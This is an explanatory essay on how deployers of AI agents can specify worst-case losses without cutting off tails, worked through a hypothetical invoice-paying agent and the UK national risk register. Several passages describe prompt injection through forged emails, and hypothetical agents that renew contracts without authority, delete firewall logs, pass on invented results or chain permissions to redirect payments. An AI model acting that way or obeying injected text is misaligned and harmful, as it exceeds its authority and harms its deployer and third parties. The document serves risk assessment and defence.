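# How deployers of AI agents should specify worst cases without truncating tails

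## What a deployer is asked when asked for the worst case

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and decides what it may access and do. Before an agent starts, someone at the deployer often has to name one worst realistic outcome, and the organisation then plans only for that outcome. Statisticians call the rare, severe end of the range of possible losses the tail. Asking for a single worst outcome tends to truncate the tail, which means leaving losses beyond some level out of the assessment although they can still happen. Methods for avoiding this come mostly from fields older than AI agents, such as emergency planning, insurance mathematics and research on human judgement.

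Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, lists the usual parts. A language model does the planning. Instructions in ordinary language set its role, a memory stores information, and tools let it act on other systems, for example by changing a database or making a payment. How much an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions, and how much it decides for itself depends on its instructions and how often a human has to approve a step.

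OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related emails, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. In OpenAI's example, an agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The payment system may allow the vendor and the amount, but nobody gave the agent authority to enter into a contract. Anyone assessing an agent therefore has to consider actions that nobody programmed.

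OpenAI says that the deployer remains responsible for those actions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) holds deployment owners accountable for outcomes and proposes a written authorisation record for each deployment. Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* is meant to be used once per agent and has a table for marking which decisions are consequential and which are reversible.

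Government forms leave even less room for an answer. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) tells teams to list as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely, then score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiply the two to get a risk score. Where a risk could end in several ways, the team may weight the outcomes or enter the highest impact score. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* calls for one likelihood and one consequence in each category of risk, and the highest rating becomes the rating for the whole project. The agency's earlier *Threshold assessment* suggested no more than 200 words of reasoning per risk. Short answers help a committee compare many projects, but a form with one cell for impact forces the person filling it in to choose a single outcome.

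### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. The agent pays up to 400 invoices a day from an account holding £3 million, and each payment can be up to £20,000 without human approval. The finance team checks the account at the end of each day. When asked for the worst realistic case, the agent's manager answers, "one wrong payment of £20,000".

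That is a sensible answer to one version of the question. TapPass' *AI agent risk assessment framework*, a software vendor's questionnaire, includes the maximum financial impact of a single incorrect decision. For this agent, £20,000 is correct, at least for the payment itself. But the agent makes hundreds of decisions between checks of the account, and 150 wrong payments of £20,000 would empty it.

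### Losses and their chances

Severity is how much harm an outcome does, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), instructs its safety teams to judge severity without considering likelihood, and to do so for every outcome of a hazard, since one hazard can end in several ways. "Worst realistic case" mixes the two, because "worst" is about severity and "realistic" is about likelihood. The manager therefore has to weigh one against the other without knowing how unlikely an outcome must be to be left out.

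The standard way of keeping both probability and severity comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* defines a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario becomes a row in a table, with its probability and its damage. Kaplan and Garrick sort the rows by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the most severe. Each running total is an exceedance probability, the chance that a loss is larger than a stated amount within a stated exposure (the amount of activity the question covers).

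Here is such a table for the invoice agent. Each row is a possible largest incident in a year of operation, and the probabilities are invented.

| Largest incident in the year | Loss | Probability | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 50% | 50% |
| A small invoice paid twice | £2,000 | 40% | 10% |
| One wrong payment at the limit | £20,000 | 7% | 3% |
| A batch of false invoices paid in one day | £300,000 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
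| Account emptied before the evening check | £3,000,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

(Kaplan and Garrick's own column includes the row itself, and so gives the chance of a loss at least that large. The last column here leaves the row out.)

The manager's answer is the third row. The table gives a 3% chance each year of a larger loss, which the form would not record. The last two rows also account for about 91% of the average loss of £24,700. These numbers are invented, and the share in practice depends on the shape of the tail.

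Multiplying likelihood by impact does not make up for the missing rows. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that this product is a common definition of risk, but Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In the British scoring system, an outcome with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, and so does one with likelihood 5 and impact 1. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no single number is enough to describe a risk, and that it takes at least the whole curve of losses and their chances.

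The table's list of scenarios is bound to be incomplete, so a row called "other" covers everything nobody has thought of. That row needs a probability like the rest, and someone has to defend the figure, because leaving it blank amounts to giving "other" a probability of zero.

Laying out the losses this way separates three things that people call the worst case. The most likely bad outcome is the small invoice paid twice. The worst possible outcome, counting only payments made in one day, is the loss of the whole £3 million. The worst plausible outcome lies somewhere between them, depending on which rows the assessor judges too improbable to consider. The UK government's "reasonable worst-case scenario" is an official version of that judgement. One assessor might stop at £300,000 and another at £20,000, and both could honestly call their choice realistic.

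### Why the exposure has to be stated

The manager's figure is the worst possible loss from one payment. It looks small because it covers little exposure, and the question didn't include how much exposure to cover. Engineers usually specify this, commonly by stating probabilities per year. Paté-Cornell (2025) gives one definition of risk as the probability of failure "in a given time frame".

Suppose that on any one run, meaning one invoice handled from start to finish, the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a serious wrong payment. At 400 invoices a day over 250 working days, it does 100,000 runs a year. The expected number of failures is 100,000 × 1/100,000, or one a year. The chance of at least one is a little different, because some years will have none and others two or three. If $p$ is the chance of failure per run and the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ runs go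 well is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

The same agent with the same flaw therefore gets very different answers depending on the period in the assessor's mind.

| Exposure | Runs | Chance of at least one failure | Level on the UK government scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice | 1 | 0.001% | Rare |
| One day | 400 | 0.4% | Rare |
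| A test before launch | 1,000 | 1% | Rare |
| One year | 100,000 | 63% | Likely |
| Five years | 500,000 | 99.3% | Almost certain |

On the British scale, "rare" means a probability below 5% and "likely" means 50% to 80%. The scale itself does not specify a period or number of runs, so two careful teams could score this agent 1 and 4 for likelihood while both following the guidance.

The third line of the table shows that a deployer who tries the agent on 1,000 invoices has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how often a model gave a bad response to each of a small set of queries, then extrapolated from the ten highest rates to the much larger numbers of queries seen in deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten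 of the true figure. That is accurate enough to be useful for a rare failure, and far better than taking a clean test to mean that the risk is zero. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in use, and the assumption fails when a fraudster finds a new kind of email.

Real queries differ in risk, which the simple formula leaves out, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of failure $p_i$ and compute the chance of at least one failure as $1-\prod(1-p_i)$. A few dangerous queries often account for much of that chance. The invoice agent, for example, may process thousands of routine bills that are nearly harmless and one well-made forgery that succeeds half the time.

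Independence is the less safe assumption. Suppose wrong payments still average one a year, each of £20,000, but come in batches of 150 because one forged instruction affects every payment the agent makes that afternoon. A batch then arrives about once in 150 years. The average loss is still £20,000 a year, and the chance of any failure in a given year falls from 63% to about 0.7%, but a single batch empties the account. A deployer cannot tell from the failure rate per run which of these two situations it is in. It has reason to expect some clustering. IMDA points out that a mistake in one step can spread through later ones, and that agents act too fast for oversight to catch every unauthorised action in time. The World Economic Forum adds that many agents in one organisation may share the same underlying model, so one weakness in it can affect all of them at once. A deployer with ten invoice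 agents should not assume that they will fail independently.

### Cutting off a tail and preventing a loss

An assessor can remove the £3 million row from the table either by deleting it or by changing the payment system so that the money cannot leave. The finished form may look the same in both cases.

Deleting rows is sometimes reasonable. FAA guidance says a safety team need not consider a hazard's effect if its probability is below 1 in 100 billion, the same threshold as in the order behind the guidance, FAA Order 8040.4C. Applied to each run of the invoice agent, this threshold would drop failures expected about once in a million years. Anyone can dispute the FAA's threshold because it is published. The manager's cut-off is never stated, and in the invented table it discards losses with a 3% chance every year. Neither cut-off makes anything safer, because the aircraft or bank account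 is still exposed to the events left out of the assessment.

Now suppose the bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £500,000. The agent can still receive and follow the forged instruction, but the loss stops at £500,000 unless the limit fails. The loss in the last row of the table falls to a sixth of its size because the limit has changed how much can actually be lost. The FAA calls this a mitigating control, which reduces the harm after things have started to go wrong. A preventative control acts earlier, for instance by blocking payment to a changed bank account until someone has telephoned the supplier.

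If a spending limit of £500,000 a day is written only in the agent's instructions, the model may misread it or a forged email may override it. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence and says payment thresholds should be enforced close to the payment itself. According to its guide, checks that only advise, such as a second model that flags doubtful cases, should play a supporting role and never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

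Forms that separate inherent risk (before new controls) from residual risk (after them) often obscure this point. A team can write "daily limit" in the controls column and lower the impact score. If nobody has tried to exceed the limit, the lower score truncates the worst case without evidence that the limit prevents it. The FAA has a sound rule that a team may count a control as existing only when objective evidence confirms it. For the invoice agent, that evidence could simply be a test payment over the limit that the bank rejected.

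### What one named scenario is good for

The manager's answer is still useful. One person who knows the work can write a single scenario in a few minutes. A vivid example like "A forged email changes a supplier's bank details and the agent sends £20,000 to a thief" will also hold a meeting's attention better than a column of percentages, and everyone in the room can see what to do about it.

Safety engineers rely on scenarios to understand how harm could come about. The FAA says a team needs this understanding before it can analyse the risk and design controls. IMDA similarly says that describing the steps an attacker might take leads to more targeted security controls than a general worry about attacks. Even a deployer with a full table of losses needs scenarios to explain them, because nobody can design a safeguard knowing only that there is a 0.5% chance of losing £3 million.

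Planning for the forged email leads a deployer to adopt the telephone check, a good control that costs little. But the check would not stop a software fault from paying 150 genuine suppliers twice.

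## The worst possible outcome: what an agent could do with its access

The telephone check protects against one way of losing the money. Instead of listing more ways, an assessor can define the worst case by the agent's access bound, which is the greatest harm the agent's permissions allow before something independent stops it, however unlikely that harm is. The assessor works this out from payment limits, account balances and lists of readable files, so two people with the same documents should reach roughly the same answer.

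One reason to leave likelihood out of the risk assessment is the way language models process text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers largely stopped that attack by making databases keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it takes in everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and defines the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, that is the worst a thief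 could do with direct access to the company's payment system.

It is also more practical to base the worst case on an agent's access than on likelihood. Likelihood depends largely on the model, which most deployers buy and cannot inspect. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether misbehaviour turns into harmful actions. Deployers can check which tools an agent has because they grant them.

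### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's guide for enterprises has three terms for what an agent could do. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before another independent decision.

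OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, so it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Suppose an employee must approve each message before it goes out. The agent can then draft emails but not send them on its own. It can still read the records, though, and the data may leave by another permitted route. If the agent can also search the web, for instance, it could put a customer's medical details into a search query, which nobody approves. The worst possible outcome is then the disclosure of every record the agent can read, and the approval step on emails does not reduce it.

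The effective blast radius also includes some harm that follows an independent decision. For example, a tired employee may approve a draft that contains another customer's details. The agent did not complete this harm alone, but it belongs in the blast radius because it can still happen with the control in force.

The access bound is close to the maximum completed effect and explicitly excludes likelihood. OpenAI is less strict about this. In a passage about agents that enterprises run themselves, it describes the blast radius as the "plausible" scope and severity of the remaining harm. An assessor who follows that wording must judge what is plausible and may truncate the tail again.

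### What government guidance covers

In version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, Singapore's IMDA separates the factors that affect impact from those that affect likelihood. For impact, it directs deployers to consider how much error the business process can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, how wide its range of actions is, and whether those actions are reversible. The likelihood factors include autonomy, complexity, and reliance on an outside supplier. Access to external systems counts toward both, because a connection can let attacks in and data out.

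A deployer could answer the impact questions without judging how well the agent behaves, and the answers would give it most of what it needs for an access bound. It would still have to calculate the bound, which for "can make payments" requires an amount, a number of payments and a period.

Reversibility matters because the harm from an irreversible action can continue after someone notices the mistake. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email it sent to an outsider. IMDA says a change becomes hard to reverse when it creates obligations elsewhere, as a contract or a sale does. It suggests human approval before payments and permanent deletions.

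One company in the framework, Dayos, scored its IT support tickets on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the other 10%, which include security changes. Dayos automates password resets because it counts them as fully reversible. If an impostor obtains a reset, a second reset restores control of the account, but the impostor may already have read what was in it. An assessor therefore has to consider whether the consequences of an action are reversible, as well as the action itself.

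The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes five hypothetical failures. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In another, an attacker gets into a customer-support agent through an outside scheduling component and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In a third, an agent that installs software patches deletes the firewall logs because an insider asked it to tidy them up and its permissions allowed it.

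The other two failures can start without an attacker. In one, agents keep handing vague tasks back and forth until the system strains, some pass on invented results, and one picks a bad tool that exposes sensitive data. In the other, several agents jointly get a payment or a record wrong, and nobody can tell which of them caused the error.

The agencies give no probabilities or financial losses for these examples. In the procurement and patching examples, the damage extends as far as the agent's permissions, well beyond the job the company intended. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

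### The access bound of the invoice agent

The invoice agent's payment limits allow £8 million a day (400 payments of £20,000), but the £3 million in the account runs out first. If $N$ is the number of payments the agent can make before the next independent check, $L$ the largest payment and $B$ the balance, then in pounds

$$\text{access bound} = \min(N \times L,\; B) = \min(8{,}000{,}000,\; 3{,}000{,}000) = 3{,}000{,}000.$$

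That is 150 times the manager's £20,000.

The evening check does not lower the bound, because at 50 payments an hour the agent could empty the account three hours into an eight-hour day, before the finance team checks it. Checking every hour would cap the loss at £1 million, but only if the payment system blocks any payment beyond the fiftieth in an hour. If 50 an hour is just the agent's usual pace, it could send all 150 payments between checks.

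Before trusting the £3 million figure, an assessor has to check whether the account has an overdraft or is refilled from the company's reserves whenever it runs low. Either would raise the bound, and large enough reserves would bring it back up to £8 million. The figure also covers only money leaving the account, not the consequences if the company can't pay wages the next day.

The £3 million bound is also the same whoever receives the money. If the agent pays 150 genuine suppliers twice, the company can ask for its money back and will probably get most of it, but thieves are less likely to return it. The assessor should therefore note beside the bound how much the company could expect to recover.

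### Harms without a cap

The worst outcome is harder to specify for the mailbox than for the bank account. To do its job, the agent reads suppliers' emails, which contain bank details, prices and contract terms. If it sends them to an outsider, no account balance limits the harm, which depends on what other people do with the information. A competitor might learn what the company pays, or a thief might copy the style of real invoices and defraud the suppliers' other customers.

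An assessor can bound the amount of information at risk even without a bound on the financial loss. If the mailbox holds six years of correspondence with 1,200 suppliers, the entry is "all correspondence with 1,200 suppliers since 2020", with no sum of money attached. This entry is awkward on a form with a field for pounds, but an invented sum would be worse because it would make the loss look capped. The company can reduce the amount of information at risk by giving the agent access to only the invoice folder, or by moving old emails out of the mailbox.

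Contracts raise a similar problem. An agent that renews a subscription to keep its work going may commit the company to far more than the first payment, but the payment limit applies only to that payment.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that IMDA includes as a case study, limits both the money its payroll agent can transfer and the data it can see. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything the director has not authorised. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, which the agent cannot disclose because it receives only reference codes.

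### Where the bound is hard to find

Assessing permissions one at a time can understate the worst case. OpenAI points out that an agent with both access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside the company could disclose that data. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) makes the more general point that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination.

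Suppose the invoice agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, but may also update suppliers' details. Together, these modest-looking permissions let the agent replace a supplier's bank account with a thief's and then pay the thief as an approved supplier, so the list no longer protects anything. Deployers should therefore look first for permissions that let an agent change the limits on its other permissions. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten tools make 45 pairs, plus longer chains. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes a more manageable method, which is to follow the connections outward from an action and record which systems and data it can reach.

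The bound also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read data today may gain write access after an update. A deployer that calculated the bound at launch would then be relying on an outdated set of permissions.

An agent with general use of a computer has a very short list of tools but can do whatever a person could do at that screen, so the assessor has to examine the user account, including the websites where it is logged in and the passwords stored in its browser. In tests of such agents by Google and Singaporean government agencies, instructions from a malicious chatbot sometimes sent an agent to arbitrary web addresses. If nobody can complete the inventory, the accurate entry is "anything this user could do". Giving the agent a separate account with a short list of permitted websites lets the assessor work out what it could do. IMDA similarly advises against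 installing OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on anyone's main work device if it holds sensitive data.

The £3 million is also only the company's own money. Agents can harm people who never agreed to deal with them. In one incident, covered in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it. A bound therefore needs a separate entry for each group of people the agent can affect. Even then, some harm will not appear in any single deployer's calculation. *How are AI agents used?* raises the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once and cause a liquidity crisis.

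### Safeguards working and safeguards failed

Any bound depends on which safeguards are assumed to hold. The table assumes the company has adopted the £500,000 daily limit at its bank and starts with a balance of £3 million. It shows the most the agent could pay out before someone intervenes. The last row assumes reserves of at least £5 million.

| State of the safeguards | Access bound |
|---|---|
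| All working | £500,000 |
| £20,000 approval threshold fails | £500,000 |
| Finance team misses the evening check for five working days | £2,500,000 |
| Bank's daily limit fails | £3,000,000 |
| Daily limit fails and the account refills automatically | £8,000,000 |

A committee needs the full table to see how much the bound depends on each safeguard, because the top row covers only the case where they all hold and the bottom row only the case where they all fail. Losing the approval threshold doesn't change the bound while the daily limit holds, but losing the daily limit adds £2.5 million, so the daily limit is the one to test first.

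The loss in the £8 million row requires two failures, so a list of single failures would miss it. This omission matters most when safeguards share a weakness and can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the same administrator's password controls both the daily limit and the automatic refills, a thief who steals it can change both.

Such a table should also include human approval. People who approve hundreds of correct actions tend to stop looking closely. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer approving all 400 invoices in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. In the row for failed approval, the deployer should assume that the reviewer approves every action.

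Stopping the agent can fail as well. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a credential valid at another service, and that revoking the credential does not stop work already under way. A deployer that has practised only one of these steps may find that payments continue. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from three US agencies for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents.

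### Using a bound that ignores likelihood

The manager could fairly object that the clerk who used to pay the invoices had the same access, and nobody refused to hire a clerk because of a possible £3 million theft. A carefully tested agent and a careless one have the same bound if they have the same permissions. Judged by the bound alone, almost any useful agent would look unacceptable. The Five Eyes agencies come close to that position, since their advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks seems to exclude one that pays invoices. IMDA, however, presents an agent that runs a payroll as an example for others to learn from.

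The objection is correct about the final decision, since whether to accept the remaining risk depends on how likely the harm is and what the agent is worth to the company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility. The comparison with the clerk is less convincing, because a clerk who received a forged email would be unlikely to send 150 payments in an afternoon.

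The bound is more useful for deciding which limits to tighten. For the invoice agent without the bank's daily limit, halving the approval threshold to £10,000 would give the reviewers more work but leave the bound at £3 million, because 400 payments of £10,000 still come to £4 million. The threshold lowers the bound only when it is below £7,500. Halving the account balance, by contrast, would halve the bound. If the company seldom pays out more than £300,000 in a day, it could keep £500,000 in the account with little inconvenience.

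Tighter limits make an agent less useful, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes the central difficulty as finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job. The limits need not be equally tight everywhere. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) criticises earlier tool-selection methods for applying the same test to a read-only search and an irreversible transfer of funds.

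David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails an invoice is not allowed to make payments from the company's account, so the agent that reads the email should not have the payment tool. The agent could extract the supplier's name and the amount, and conventional software could then make the payment using bank details that the agent cannot edit. A forged invoice might still get through, but the money would go to a real supplier, who could send it back.

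## The reasonable worst case in government risk registers

An access bound ignores likelihood, but emergency planners usually use it to decide how bad a case to prepare for. The UK government does this for the whole country in its classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the public version is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

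The invoice agent's manager made the same kind of judgement alone in a few minutes, whereas in government it takes many people and several rounds of review.

### How officials build a scenario

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) and an extract of internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describe the process in detail. Some details have since changed, including the time horizon for hazards, but later editions of the register describe much the same stages.

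Every risk belongs to a government department, which drafts the scenario for it. The Lords committee calls the choice of scenario a subjective judgement. The department consults its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. Outsiders sometimes draft scenarios too. Hapgood, Angling and colleagues wrote a set for space weather at officials' request, after a 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland prompted a review of natural hazards, and they describe it in *Development of space weather reasonable worst‐case scenarios* (2021). Each scenario covers conditions in space that could disrupt one kind of infrastructure, such as power grids or satellites. They advise planners to treat the set as an ensemble, because a severe event would bring many of these conditions at once.

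A risk also has to pass some tests to get onto the list. Under the guidance the Inquiry released, there generally had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable. The harm had to be large enough to pose a major challenge for those responding. (The guidance also prints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small. Small probabilities are easy to get wrong even in the document that sets the threshold.)

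The other main test was whether a scenario was generic enough to represent a type of emergency, so officials could leave out a risk if a more likely one had similar consequences. They could also leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it. That is understandable in a planning document, but a lack of evidence does not make an event improbable, and new technologies tend to have short track records.

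Independent groups of experts, in areas such as cyber attacks, natural hazards and behavioural science, then review the draft scenario. The department fills in a template with the scenario's likelihood and impact, and its chief scientific adviser checks the result. Finally, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees that include ministers sign off the whole assessment. The department that writes a scenario also has to prepare for it, so it has a reason to prefer a mild one. Outside review gives some protection against this, but few deployers of AI agents have anything like it.

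### Scores for likelihood and impact

The 2026 register has five likelihood bands. They cover the next five years for hazards and accidents but only two years for malicious threats, because threats can change much more quickly. The last two columns below convert each band to a yearly chance, assuming it is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, hazards | Yearly chance, malicious threats |
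|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |

A flood with a 10% chance over five years and a cyber attack with a 10% chance over two years both score 4, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year. Still, the register lists the periods, so a reader can correct for this. It also divides probabilities below 5% into three bands, so it separates rare events better than the government's toolkit for AI projects, which gives all of them its lowest score.

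Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences across these dimensions drive the overall score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register said only that officials combined the scores into one.

The rule for combining impact scores strongly affects a scenario's overall score. The UK Health Security Agency averages them in its register of health risks, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). Suppose a scenario scores 5 for deaths and 1 on each of two other measures. The average is 2.3, which looks like a limited problem, whereas a score based on the worst consequence would be at or near 5.

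### The "disease X" entry

"Disease X" is the World Health Organization's term for a possible future pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified yet. The UK government gives it a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance within five years, and the top impact score of 5. In the scenario, up to 50% of the population falls ill. According to the guide, the true share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen.

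The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) has the rest of the arithmetic for its pandemic scenario, which also assumes that half the population falls ill. Of those who do, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. That comes to about 1.34 million people in hospital and up to 840,000 deaths, if nothing the government or the public does slows the disease. (Editions of the register before 2023 based the scenario on an influenza-like illness.)

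If 60% of people fell ill with the same fatality rate, about a million would die. If the share stayed at 50% but 5% of the sick died, the death toll would be about 1.7 million. The register has no entry for either case, though the government's caveat allows for the first and the scenario doesn't rule out the second.

The matrix on which officials plot the risks would not distinguish these cases anyway. The top band of the 2025 edition's fatality scale starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an emergency that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 1.7 million. The department therefore truncates the tail twice, first when it picks the scenario and again when it converts the deaths into a score.

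UKHSA took a different view of disease X in a document published a month before the 2026 register. The document uses the same basic method as the register, but UKHSA did not score disease X because it considered the method inappropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but says this cannot be guaranteed.

### What the likelihood refers to

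A likelihood of 5–25% could be the chance of a pandemic just like the one in the scenario, one at least that bad, or any pandemic at all. Official documents do not make clear which. The Cabinet Office's 2023 methodology describes likelihood as the percentage chance of the reasonable worst-case scenario occurring at least once, but later describes the matrix's horizontal axis as the likelihood "of each risk" occurring at least once. The 2025 edition repeats both wordings, and the 2026 guide refers to the chance of "a risk" occurring. UKHSA consistently uses likelihood to mean the chance of the scenario, but does not say whether a worse event would count.

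The invented losses for the invoice agent illustrate the difference. Suppose the company picks the £300,000 batch of false invoices as its reasonable worst case and scores it over one year using the register's bands.

| What the likelihood refers to | Chance in the year | Score | Chance × £300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That scenario only | 2.5% | 3 | £7,500 |
| That scenario or anything worse | 3% | 3 | £9,000 |
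| Any loss from wrong payments | 50% | 5 | £150,000 |

The true average loss in that example was £24,700 a year, and none of the three matches it. Using the chance of any loss overstates the risk sixfold, because it counts every duplicated £2,000 invoice as a £300,000 fraud. The other two understate it. The chance of "that scenario or anything worse" is effectively an exceedance probability, so it includes the year in which the account is emptied, but that year's loss is counted as £300,000 instead of £3 million.

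The chance of one exact scenario, such as precisely 50% of the population falling ill, is close to useless because it is practically zero, and every added detail makes it smaller. In the register's river flood scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Presumably a sixteen-day flood would count too. If so, the likelihood applies to a range of floods, and nobody has published where that range ends.

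History gives a rough check on the pandemic score. There have been five fast-spreading pandemics in about 126 years (influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Covid-19). At that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is about 18%, inside the 5–25% band. If only the 1918 pandemic was severe enough to count, the chance falls to about 4%, one band lower. The published score fits the chance of any pandemic better than the chance of one as bad as the scenario. This is weak evidence, because the scenario assumes no countermeasures while the real death tolls reflect some, and because officials may have used models that give a higher figure for severe pandemics.

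An entry in the risk matrix means different things depending on what its likelihood covers. If the likelihood covers the scenario and anything worse, the plotted impact is the minimum for such an event. If it covers the whole risk, the plotted impact is close to the most planners consider plausible, and most actual events would be milder. Two departments could each follow the guidance and fill in the matrix differently, and a minister comparing their entries could not tell. Asking for the likelihood of the scenario "or worse" would remove most of the problem.

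### What happens to the excluded extremes

The published method sets no probability below which a department may exclude an extreme outcome. The threshold of 1 in 100,000 is used to decide whether a risk gets onto the list, not how severe its scenario should be.

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale that matches phrases to probabilities, and the 2025 register prints it beside the likelihood scores. On that scale "highly unlikely" means 5–25%, the same band as disease X. Read literally, the definition of a reasonable worst case would exclude the government's own pandemic scenario and every other scenario that scores 4 or less. Officials evidently mean something rarer, but each department has to decide how rare.

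Many entries in the 2025 edition have a short section on variations. The pandemic variations include a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection. They differ in the kind of disease, and none is a larger version of the main scenario. The main variation for poor air quality is milder and more likely than the scenario itself. A few variations are worse, such as a bird flu strain that causes severe disease in people, with deaths expected, but the entry gives this variation no separate likelihood or impact score.

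A reasonable worst case can be milder than an event that has already happened. The 2001 outbreak of foot and mouth disease led to the culling of over 6 million animals in the UK. The 2025 scenario involves about 1.9 million, because the government has since tightened its rules on moving livestock and improved its control policies. The lower figure may well be right, since an old disaster should not set the worst case forever if the controls are better now. But the 2001 figure is still a good estimate of what could happen if the controls failed, and the register has no entry for that case.

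Some extremes appear under another entry. The scenario for an emerging infectious disease involves up to 2,000 cases before the authorities contain it, and an outbreak that escapes containment belongs to the pandemic entry. Grouping can also hide extremes, because officials combine some sensitive risks into one point on the matrix by averaging their scores. An impact of 5 and an impact of 3 then appear together as a 4.

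Combinations of emergencies are another gap. The guidance released by the Inquiry says the assessment scored only single events, though the guidance asked departments to note which risks could cause or aggravate one another. The eight linked scenarios in the 2026 register partly fix this. But the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026) still found in November that most resilience plans address one emergency at a time, even though several could happen together or trigger one another.

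### Why planners draw a line anyway

The official reason for excluding highly unlikely versions of a risk is to let public bodies plan in proportion. A government that built enough hospitals and mortuaries for the worst imaginable pandemic would have little money left to prepare for floods. A specific scenario also gives public bodies something to measure their plans against. A hospital can work out how many beds it would need if 4% of the sick required admission, but not if it is told only to expect a very bad pandemic.

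The other official reason for using a reasonable worst case is to make risks comparable. Without a common rule, according to the guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. In its reply to the 2021 Lords report, the UK government said its own review had recognised the strengths of a single, consistent method.

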